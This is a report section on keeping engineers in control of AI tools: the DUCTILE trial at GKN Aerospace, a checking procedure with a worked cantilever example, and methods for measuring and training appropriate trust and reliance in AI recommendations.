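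### DUCTILE at GKN Aerospace

Another way to limit errors is to keep the language model out of the engineering calculations, as in DUCTILE, an approach that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tried at GKN Aerospace. The language model reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files, plans the steps and writes scripts to connect them. Programs that the company has already verified do the calculations. The engineer approves the plan, reviews the results and remains responsible for them.

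The task was to prepare new loads for a stress analysis of the structure at the rear of a jet engine's turbine. The new data had changed from metric to imperial units, came in a different file format, and used different names for the points where the loads act. The engine manufacturer had also asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04. A conventional script would have stopped at the new file format, and the wrong names would have made the stress analysis fail. But failing to convert the units or apply the factor of 1.04 would have produced no error message.

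The agent handled all four changes correctly in all ten runs. In each run, a program compared the final loads with a reference that a company expert had checked, and a language model reviewed the script. The expert then reviewed the model's verdicts and agreed with all ten.

Even a perfect score on ten runs shows with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 90% would take 29 passes without a failure, and 99% would take 299. The ten runs also repeated a single task, so they don't show how the agent would handle a different kind of change. The team had also helped the agent in advance. The task description mentioned the factor of 1.04, and the team had to add unwritten steps to the procedure that experienced engineers already knew.

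Verified programs are unlikely to make arithmetic errors, but they can still produce wrong results from wrong inputs. The designers of the Sleipner A platform used established software, and the error was in the model they gave it.

Two engineers at the company did the task with the agent and supervised it very differently. One, who was used to working with agents, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps, let the agent finish, and then inspected the script and the output files. The other, who had no such experience, asked for one step at a time and had the agent read the inputs, process a single load case and show the result before going on. Both ended up with the same correct files.

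Since the agent made no mistakes, the trial can't show which engineer would have been more likely to catch one. Working step by step taught the second engineer how the task and the tool worked, which should help in judging the next result. But this approach takes more of the engineer's time and could lead to approval fatigue if the same task is repeated every week.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues worry that supervising agents could become exhausting. They point to software engineering, where agents have taken over many of the small problems that programmers enjoyed solving and left them with more intense but less fulfilling work. They distinguish dexterity with tools and file formats, which an agent can take over, from the judgement of whether a result makes physical sense, which the engineer must keep. They see a risk that companies under deadline pressure will not give engineers time to develop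 that judgement. Evidence from two engineers on one task can neither confirm nor dispel this worry, but a company can watch for it by asking its engineers and by recording how long reviews take as the number of agent-made analyses grows.

The French grid operator RTE is trying a similar division of work for studies of its network. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe agents that plan a study and call RTE's simulator, while an expert validates the plan and the results. The software can export the whole study as a script, so another engineer can rerun it without the agents. It also filters long lists of results before they reach the language model. This is reasonable, but the engineer needs access to the full list. The paper reports successful early tests but no measured success rates.

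### Designers who take the top suggestion

Those systems give the engineer a finished result to review. Other tools suggest one part at a time, which ought to keep the designer thinking. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka et al., 2025) tested both approaches with ten people who designed a gearbox for a wind turbine. In "Explore" mode, the AI generated many complete gearboxes, and the designer compared them. In "Copilot" mode, the AI ranked possible next parts and positions, showing a percentage for each position, and the designer chose among them.

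Some participants in Copilot mode took the AI's top suggestion every time. One said they knew little about gears and would trust the AI. But one of the two experienced gear designers also did this, and when the AI gave every position the same percentage, he became frustrated instead of using his own judgement. Others overrode the top suggestion, for example because the part was too expensive.

The percentages probably encouraged this behaviour. They are the model's estimate of how likely each choice is to come next, given the gearboxes it was trained on and the target values. They don't measure the probability that the finished gearbox will work. The other experienced designer said he had no confidence that the gears could carry the load, because the tool showed no load ratings.

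Of the ten participants, only three met all the requirements in Explore mode and one in Copilot mode, though they had ten minutes for each. They still rated their confidence in their designs at an average of 3.5 out of 5 in Explore mode and 3.1 in Copilot mode. Seven would choose Copilot mode for daily work, and half said it gave them more control. Choosing each part evidently makes designers feel in control, but a designer who accepts every top suggestion decides no more than one who accepts a finished gearbox.

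Designers can also make mistakes when they set up the problem for the AI. In the earlier study *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked seven people with engineering backgrounds to design an engine bracket with software that generates shapes from loads and limits. All of them knew this type of task, but only one produced a bracket that met the requirements for both shape and strength. Many had entered the loads or the maximum dimensions incorrectly, so the software optimised the bracket for the wrong problem. One participant was also reluctant to correct a generated shape by hand, for fear of spoiling an optimised design.

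### A procedure for checking a design or analysis

The errors described so far have different causes, so no single check would find them all. An engineer can work through six steps, starting before opening the AI's answer:

1. **Restate the requirements.** List every requirement from the original specification, with its units, and count them. Where a sentence has two possible meanings, write down which one applies or ask. This would have caught the L-shaped bracket and the doubled demand.
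2. **Estimate first.** Work out roughly what the main results should be, by hand or from an earlier design. A rough estimate exposes errors of a factor of two or more, such as confused units. It won't reveal that someone forgot to multiply by 1.04.
3. **Inspect the inputs and boundary conditions.** Boundary conditions describe how the model supports and loads the structure. Read the loads, dimensions, materials and supports in the file that the solver used, because the agent's summary may describe what it meant to do. This is the step most likely to catch a missing factor or a bracket with the wrong loads.
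4. **Test limiting cases.** Change the model in a way that has a predictable result. With no load, nothing should bend. If the operator's break lasts for most of the shift, the operator's busy time should fall, but in the faulty factory models it would have stayed high. In a finite-element analysis, make the elements smaller and see whether the stress changes. At Sleipner A, it would have.
5. **Recompute by another method.** Use a different formula, program or type of model, and start from the specification. A second analysis that reads the agent's files will repeat any error in them, and a second AI may share the first one's blind spots.
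6. **Record the decision.** Note the version of the design, the estimate, the checks and their results, any difference and its explanation, and who accepted the output. State which changes would make the analysis invalid.

No experiment has tested this procedure as a whole, so the case for it rests on the errors that each step would have caught. The procedure takes time, and not every part needs all six steps. For a bracket that holds a cable, the first three may be enough and may take ten minutes. A load-bearing part of a jet engine needs all six, and someone other than the engineer should do the fifth.

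### A worked example

Suppose a machine needs a horizontal steel cantilever, a bar fixed at one end and free at the other, that is 1 m long and 40 mm square. It carries 1 kN, roughly the weight of 100 kg, at its free end, which must not move down by more than 5 mm. An agent builds a finite-element model and reports that the tip moves by 0.5 mm, a tenth of the limit.

The engineer has already restated the requirements, including that 40 mm is the full width of the bar, and made an estimate. For a load *P* at the tip of a cantilever of length *L*, the deflection is *PL*³/(3*EI*). *E* is the stiffness of the material, about 200 GPa for steel, and *I* describes how strongly the cross-section resists bending. For a square bar of side *a*, *I* = *a*⁴/12, so the formula becomes:

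deflection = 4*PL*³/(*Ea*⁴) = 4 × 1,000 × 1³ / (200 × 10⁹ × 0.04⁴) ≈ 0.0078 m, or 7.8 mm

The bar therefore fails the requirement, although the agent's report shows it passing easily. The two results differ by a factor of 16, far more than the simplifications in the formula could explain.

The size of the difference helps the engineer find the cause. Deflection is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the side, and 2⁴ is 16, so the agent may have used a bar twice as thick. But a bar supported at both ends with the load in the middle also bends one-sixteenth as much as a cantilever, so the agent may have got the supports wrong instead. The engineer opens the solver's input file. The support is correct, but the bar is 80 mm square and weighs 50 kg, while a 40 mm bar would weigh about 13 kg. Some geometry programs define a box by half its width, and the agent had entered 40 mm as the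 half-width.

| | Correct bar, 40 mm square | Agent's bar, 80 mm square |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection at the tip | 7.8 mm | 0.49 mm |
| Highest bending stress | 94 MPa | 12 MPa |
| Mass | 12.6 kg | 50 kg |

Some of the other checks would have missed this error. Using smaller elements would only have given a more exact answer for the wrong bar. Doubling the length makes the deflection eight times larger for the right bar or the wrong one, so the agent's model would have passed that test. A colleague who ran the agent's file in a different program would also have got 0.49 mm.

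The engineer rejects the analysis and chooses a 50 mm bar, which the formula predicts will deflect by 3.2 mm. The agent then has to rerun the analysis for the new size. If it still confuses the width and the half-width, it will report 0.2 mm. The engineer records the error, the new size and the expected 3.2 mm before opening the new result.

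## Measuring trust and reliance in a trial

To learn whether a team's trust is calibrated, the organisers of a trial have to give the team many recommendations, including wrong ones, and record what people do with each. One caught error, such as an engineer noticing that a bar is 80 mm thick instead of 40 mm, isn't enough. The organisers also have to know which recommendations were right, because measuring the engineers alone can't show whether their trust matches the tool's trustworthiness.

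### Trust questionnaires

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found thirty measures in research up to 2020, more than half of them questionnaires. Of the established questionnaires, researchers most often use a set of 12 statements that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate how far they agree with statements that the system is reliable, has integrity, is deceptive or is likely to cause harm. Researchers can report trust and distrust separately or combine them into one score.

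According to Kohn and colleagues, this scale tends to produce favourable answers and is less sensitive than some others. It also treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although some studies suggest that people can feel both. A grid operator who trusts a tool's load forecasts but distrusts its switching plans might get the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion about either.

Newer scales are often shorter. The Trust in Automated Systems Test (2020) has nine statements about how well people understand the system and how well it performs. Some researchers ask a single question, or only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last time. People can answer such a question dozens of times in a session, which shows how their trust changes after an error. However, researchers often invent their own question, which makes results hard to compare. A trial could use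 an established scale before and after the tasks, and repeat one of its questions between them.

A trust score alone can't show whether engineers' trust is calibrated. Even if a team knows that its tool is right 90% of the time, it can't say which questionnaire score would match that accuracy. The team can get closer to measuring calibration by asking engineers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right, separately for familiar and unusual cases, and comparing their answers with the tool's test results. This measures only beliefs about accuracy, which are part of trust.

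Questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in a trial with software developers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial gave 16 experienced developers a total of 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

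The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had logged the times themselves, so a lack of data doesn't explain their mistake. But nobody did the same task with and without AI, and it is hard to compare two sets of different tasks from memory.

The slowdown itself is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with newer tools, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without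 AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks from the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

Self-reports are still doubtful, even though AI now helps more. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

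These studies measured speed rather than trust. But an engineer who says a tool has improved their decisions is making the same kind of comparison with even less information, because most engineers never learn how a rejected recommendation would have turned out.

### Behaviour and physical signals

Behaviour is easier to record than belief because software can log each decision without interrupting anyone. However, people can behave the same way for different reasons. Kohn and colleagues describe most of the measures below and several of their weaknesses.

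| Measure | Usual interpretation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | People who accept more trust more | They may have reached the same answer alone, or had no time to check |
| Changed answers | People who switch to the AI's answer rely on it | Switching from a right answer to a wrong one also counts |
| Checking | People who check more trust less | Operators with little to do may check out of boredom, and opening a chart is not the same as reading it |
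| Time to decide | Quick acceptance means high trust | Easy cases are quick too |
| Time to react to a fault | A slow reaction means too much trust | The operator may have been busy, and research results are mixed |
| Eye movements | People who watch the AI less trust it more | They may be looking at an alarm, or know which reading matters |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Less stress means more trust | Both also respond to workload and other sources of stress |

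Researchers interpret both a fast decision and a slow reaction to a fault as signs of trust. If a trial reports only "response time", the same result could therefore indicate either high or low trust.

Kohn and colleagues consider eye tracking the most useful physical measure and advise against relying mainly on heart rate or skin conductance. These signals may be more useful for measuring workload. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, used heart-rate variability to measure workload in a method for testing AI advice with grid operators. The method also includes performance logs, a trust questionnaire and an interview, but the published pilot had only one participant.

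The laboratory also had to define good performance, since operators can often protect a grid in several ways. It measured how long they took, how much they changed on the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits. Researchers testing switching advice could use similar scores to decide in advance which plans are acceptable, so that they don't treat every departure from the AI's plan as a mistake.

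### Two teams and 200 recommendations

Suppose two teams of engineers each judge the same 200 recommendations. Of these, 180 are right and 20 contain seeded errors, which the organisers planted to see whether the engineers catch them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 171 of 180 | 126 of 180 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 64% |
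| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 10% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.95 | +0.38 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the team accepts (12/20 for Team A). The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that it rejects (9/180). Each rate has its own denominator, so the large number of right recommendations doesn't lower the over-reliance rate.

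Team A's overall acceptance rate makes its reliance look almost perfectly calibrated, because the team accepted 91.5% of the advice from a tool that was right 90% of the time. But the team accepted more than half of the tool's errors.

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish right advice from wrong advice (sensitivity) from how willing they are to accept any advice (bias). If *R* is the share of right recommendations that a team accepts and *W* is the share of wrong ones, then:

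*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For Team A, *d′* = 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39. For Team B, *d′* = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81. A *d′* of zero means a team accepts right and wrong advice equally often, as Pieter did when he rejected 5% at random. The value of *c* is negative when a team leans towards accepting advice and positive when it leans towards rejecting it.

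Sensitivity helps predict what would happen if a team became more or less strict. If Team A became strict enough to accept only 10% of the wrong advice, the model predicts that it would accept about 54% of the right advice, compared with Team B's 70%. This assumes that each team's impressions of right and wrong advice follow two normal curves of equal width, and 200 decisions are too few to test that assumption properly.

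### Which team is better?

Team A made 21 mistaken decisions and Team B made 56, so Team A is better if all mistakes are equally bad. If accepting an error is *L* times as bad as rejecting good advice, Team A's total loss is 12*L* + 9 and Team B's is 2*L* + 54. The two are equal when *L* = 4.5, and above that Team B is better.

That figure applies only to the trial, where one recommendation in ten was wrong. If the real tool is wrong once in a hundred times and the teams behave as they did in the trial, Team B is better only when an accepted error is at least 50 times as bad as a needless rejection. This is because when there are fewer errors to catch, Team B rejects more correct recommendations for each error it catches.

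Organisers should estimate these costs before they see the results, so that they can't choose whichever cost makes their preferred team or tool look better. They should also count the time engineers spend on checks, since a team might catch every error and still miss the operator's deadline.

### What the engineers thought first

None of these rates shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If an engineer and the AI reach the same answer independently, the log records an acceptance, but the engineer may not have relied on the AI. Two further measures address this by comparing the engineer's answers before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found these measures in about half of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

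Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer, counting only cases where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose Team A had written down its own answer each time before it saw the AI's:

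| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 150 cases, all kept | 30 cases, 21 corrected |
| AI wrong | 14 cases, 8 kept | 6 cases, all still wrong |

The team's RAIR is 21/30, or 70%, and its RSR is 8/14, or 57%. Of the 171 right recommendations it accepted, 150 confirmed the team's own answer. Six of the 12 wrong recommendations it accepted repeated mistakes the team had already made. RSR leaves out those six because the AI didn't cause them, but a wrong part is just as dangerous whether the team or the AI made the mistake first. A trial should therefore report the over-reliance rate as well.

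Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both RSR and RAIR for 223 dermatologists, who each classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant. Their RAIR was only 10%, so they mostly kept their first answer. Their RSR of 86% is therefore weak evidence that they were good at spotting bad advice. They corrected 139 wrong answers and gave up 82 right ones, so their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

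Asking people for a first answer can change how they use advice, and in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues it increased over-reliance. If engineers will normally see the recommendation first, some of them should work that way in the trial. The organisers can't calculate RAIR or RSR for that group, but they can still measure its over-reliance and under-reliance.

### How much can 20 errors show?

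Team B missed two of 20 errors, or 10%. The 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 1% to 32%. A team that misses nearly a third of all errors could therefore get this result by chance.

The trial provides good evidence that the two teams differ in how often they accept errors. If they were equally likely to do so, a gap as large as 12 against 2 would occur only about twice in 1,000 trials. The evidence that Team B is better at telling right advice from wrong is much weaker. The gap in *d′* is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.51, so it could easily be due to chance, and Team B may simply be less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

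A team would have to catch all of about 300 seeded errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the team would have to review 3,000 recommendations, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If one in a hundred is wrong, it would have to review 30,000, which takes 1,000 hours.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every decision as independent. An engineer who doesn't know about a load case will miss every error that involves it. Thirty errors judged by each of ten engineers therefore give less information than 300 independent decisions would. The organisers should report each engineer's results as well as the average.

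Most companies can therefore use a trial to detect serious over-reliance, but not to prove that engineers almost never miss an error. If a missed error could kill someone, the company also needs an independent check.

### Planning the trial

The participants should be the engineers who will use the tool. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, often recruited online. Seven experiments also used a simulated AI. Results from lay people can help a designer choose what to test, but they don't show whether a licensed operator would notice a wrong switching plan.

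The errors should come from the tool's own test records where possible, since people who invent errors may choose ones that are unusually easy to see. They should also vary in difficulty. These examples use errors from earlier cases:

| Difficulty | Error in a stress analysis | Error in a switching plan | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All loads are a thousand times too small | The plan uses a substation that the screen shows as out of service | A quick look |
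| Moderate | The agent read pounds-force as newtons | The plan needs a breaker that the shift log lists as faulty | A rough estimate, or a look at the log |
| Hard | The agent left out the customer's factor of 1.04 | The plan relieves the line but makes the voltage too low | The original request, or a separate voltage calculation |

The organisers should report the results for each difficulty level separately. A team that catches all ten easy errors and none of the ten hard ones has the same 50% over-reliance rate as a team that catches half of each, but the two teams need different help.

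Engineers should also do some comparable cases without AI. This shows whether the AI improves their decisions, and whether they would have made the same errors without it. Each engineer can work with and without AI on different cases, and the organisers can vary the order and the cases between engineers. In METR's second trial, developers could choose which tasks to submit, and they held back those they didn't want to do without AI. To avoid this, the organisers of an engineering trial should choose the cases themselves and keep the sessions without AI short.

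A trial needs several sessions because trust changes with experience, and results from the first hour may mostly reflect how well people have learned the interface. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments follow reliance over time. Four sessions over two months would show whether engineers check the tool's output less as they get used to it. At least one session should include the alarms, phone calls and deadlines of a busy shift.

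Seeded errors belong in a simulator or in copied files, because an error missed in live work could reach the plant. Participants should know beforehand that some recommendations may be wrong, as users of any real tool should, but not how many or which ones.

### Do seeded errors make people too watchful?

An engineer who finds three wrong recommendations in one morning during a trial will probably look hard for a fourth, but may stop looking if the real tool makes only one mistake a month. The trial would then make the team seem safer than it is.

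An uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues provides some evidence for this objection. Participants who saw the software's calculations rejected 76% of the wrong advice when the software was wrong in 35% of missions, but only 65% when it was wrong in 10%. Real tools may be wrong much less often than that, so people may miss an even larger share of the tools' errors.

Using the real error rate would avoid the problem, but the trial might then need tens of thousands of recommendations. Three compromises can help:

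- Give one group an error in every ten recommendations and another an error in every fifty. If the second group misses a much larger share, the team should expect still more misses in real use.
- Look separately at the first error each engineer meets, before the trial has taught them to expect more. Forty engineers provide forty such results.
- Put long runs of correct advice before some of the errors, and compare the results with those for errors that come close together.

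If the organisers can do none of these, they should treat the share of errors people caught as a best case. A poor result is still a concern, because engineers who miss 60% of errors when they have good reason to be suspicious are unlikely to do better when they expect the tool to be right.

### When agreement passes for calibration

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance simply by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. In a typical study, researchers make the AI better or worse and check whether people follow it more or less. Pieter would pass such a test if he rejected more recommendations at random when the tool was less accurate, even though he can't recognise a wrong one.

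Measures that account for correctness can also mislead if they combine responses to right and wrong advice into one score. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Reporting separate rates for right and wrong advice avoids this problem.

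Benk and Sokol also point to a more basic problem, which better formulas can't fix. Calibration assumes that the right answer is known and that everyone agrees what the problem is. In their example, a hiker asks an AI for the shorter of two paths as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was justified in trusting the answer, but should have asked about shelter, or whether to go on at all.

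A trial can wrongly record an operator as under-relying on the AI if it scores the AI's advice against the wrong goal. For example, a grid tool may correctly identify the switching plan that most reduces the load on a line, when the operator needs a plan that leaves tomorrow's maintenance possible. If the trial marks the tool's plan as correct, it will count an operator who rejects that plan as under-relying on the AI.

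Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and many engineering checks are of that kind, such as whether an agent converted its units. But there is often no definite answer to which of three bridge designs a city should build, and organisers would learn little about how well the engineers chose by counting accepted recommendations. For such decisions, they could ask experienced colleagues who don't know what the AI recommended to judge whether the engineers considered the right goals and alternatives. This is slower and more subjective than calculating an acceptance rate, but it assesses how the engineers made the decision, which the rate doesn't measure.

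### Estimating trust during the work

A trial gives results only after it ends. Some researchers want software to estimate an engineer's trust continuously and step in when it is too high or too low. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot built to do this. It keeps one score from 0 to 1 for how much the user seems to trust the system and another for how trustworthy the system seems to be. If the scores differ by more than a set threshold, the chatbot warns the user and changes how it responds.

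The researchers tried their design in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, with 144 steps in total, and found three faults in it. The trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. Setting thresholds according to risk did not make the interventions depend on risk. The chatbot also responded to excessive trust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases where they were used.

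The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's output, so it has the same weakness as an acceptance rate. Pieter's two scores would be close together, so the software would not intervene. The trustworthiness score is no more reliable, because it relies on an observer's judgement instead of a measurement of the answers. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

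In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) measure miscalibration as the reward a team lost by following the wrong opinions, without considering the person's state of mind. For Team A, that would be the loss of 12*L* + 9 calculated above. They also trained software on past decisions to predict whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right in a given case. On three existing datasets, following its predictions would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions.

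No one in that study saw the predictions while making a decision, so it isn't clear that people would follow them at the right times. The software also has to learn from known outcomes, which a design office may not have for years. A label such as "trust the AI here" is itself advice from a machine, so before adopting one, a control room would need to test it in the same way as the original tool, with some wrong labels among the right ones.

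## Training engineers and tracking reliance in service

If a trial shows that engineers accept too many wrong recommendations, they may need to experience the AI's mistakes themselves during training. Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology suggest that this is necessary because the easiest response, warning them that the AI makes mistakes, does little.

### Warning people of failures, or letting them meet some

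In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The researchers then recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

Participants who had met failures in training checked significantly more, though still not always enough. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that only 21% followed it. Because that is about five people, the experiment is better evidence that the training changed how much people checked than that it prevented errors.

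A companion study, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), looked at failures in which the aid gives no alert. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They learned to find and fix faults by hand, then trained with the aid. All were told that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

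| | Only warned | Trained on silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each group had only about a dozen people, but the gap at the first silent failure is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second silent failure, the warned students had learned the same lesson from the first, but in a real plant the first may do the damage.

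Students who had learned in training that the aid could miss a fault watched the system more closely, but checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. The reverse also seems to hold. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was quiet. They welcome this result because it shows that people can trust one function of a tool and doubt another, which Lee and See call specificity. Training therefore needs to include failures of each function.

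Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested a larger group of 88 engineering students on a similar task. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had already encountered one that day followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had encountered the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92%. The students with the early failure did not take reliably longer to decide.

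That failure had happened at most about two hours earlier, so the result doesn't show how long the lesson lasts, and all the participants were students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing failures seems to make over-reliance rarer, but some people still follow wrong advice.

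### A training sequence

These results suggest an order for training, although nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Teach the conditions of use.** Engineers see the tool's test results for each type of case, with real examples of its failures. A grid operator should leave knowing that the tool does badly with two substations out, and that it never checks voltage.
2. **Practise without the AI.** The trainee diagnoses faults or analyses parts unaided until they pass a test. Reichenbach and colleagues required this before anyone saw the aid. Without it, a trainee may open the right readings and not know what they mean.
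3. **Practise with the AI while it works.** The trainee learns the screens, how long a proper check takes, and which readings could contradict each kind of advice.
4. **Add seeded errors of several kinds.** These should include a fault the AI doesn't report, a wrong diagnosis, a right diagnosis with a wrong action, and sound reasoning from old data. For a stress engineer, they might be a missing load case, a wrong unit, a wrong support and results from an earlier version of the part. The instructor reveals each error afterwards, because a trainee learns nothing from one they never discover.
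5. **Review the trainee's own record.** This shows the wrong advice they accepted, the right advice they rejected and what they looked at each time. Without the rejections, training could produce engineers who catch every error by refusing everything.

Trainers should not judge the second step by work that trainees did with AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. A second chatbot, designed to guide students instead of supplying answers, raised practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores. A company that gives its trainees an AI tutor should therefore choose one that withholds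 answers, and should test the trainees without the tutor.

### AI in nuclear operator simulators

Nuclear operators already train in full-scale simulators, and suppliers now want to add AI. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions announced in October 2026 that they would work together. GSE plans tools that let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language, summarise a crew's performance, adapt quizzes to each trainee and explain the physics of the particular plant. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators, which would bring its software much closer to plant operation than document search does.

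The companies say this will make Nuclearn's AI more useful to the people who run the plants. They report no results, so there is no evidence yet that it trains operators better or teaches them when to doubt an AI.

Writing scenarios faster could help with the fourth step above, since a good programme needs many different errors. But the announcement mentions no scenarios in which the AI's advice is wrong, so buyers should ask for them. Instructors would also have to check the explanations, because a well-worded mistake about plant physics could reach every crew. An adviser trained on a simulator will probably perform best in that simulator, so crews who use it only there may expect too much of it in the plant, where sensors drift and valves stick in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

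### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen and clinics can count how often doctors find one. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), specialists who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies had AI on some days and not on others. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

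Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a warning sign rather than a demonstrated effect, because something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the kinds of patients that doctors examined without the AI may have differed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

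| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The improvement with the AI was statistically reliable only for the less experienced doctors, and neither group changed reliably between the first period and the last. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

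Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and their designs may explain the difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the last measurements began, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the tool, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

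A control room is more like the Polish clinics than the Norwegian ones. Its AI works on most days and then goes down during a shift, and the operator does not have months to recover.

### Evidence from engineers and software developers

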